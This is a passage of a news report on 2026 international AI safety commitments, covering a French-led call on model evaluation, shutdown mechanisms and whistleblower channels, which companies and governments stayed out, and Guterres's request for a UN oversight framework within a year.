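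The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The signers also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public database, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Even without a treaty, the database could give small countries test results they could not afford to produce.

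Libnanews noted that France's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The call also does little to bind the companies that stayed out. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted the absence of Google and Meta, as well as the American and Chinese governments. But Google and Meta must still follow the AI Act in Europe, and its requirements overlap with much of the call.

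Bessent attended the meeting for the United States, and Britain and Japan also took part without signing. The US government is apparently willing to discuss these risks with other governments, as long as they don't ask it to accept their supervision.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

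In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting where governments discuss how to govern it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*. The panel can report on dangers but can't inspect companies. A General Assembly resolution endorsing Guterres's framework would not bind members. Binding rules would normally need a treaty, which the United States could decline to join, or a Security Council resolution, which the United States or China could veto.

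Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework with an American president who has already rejected global oversight.
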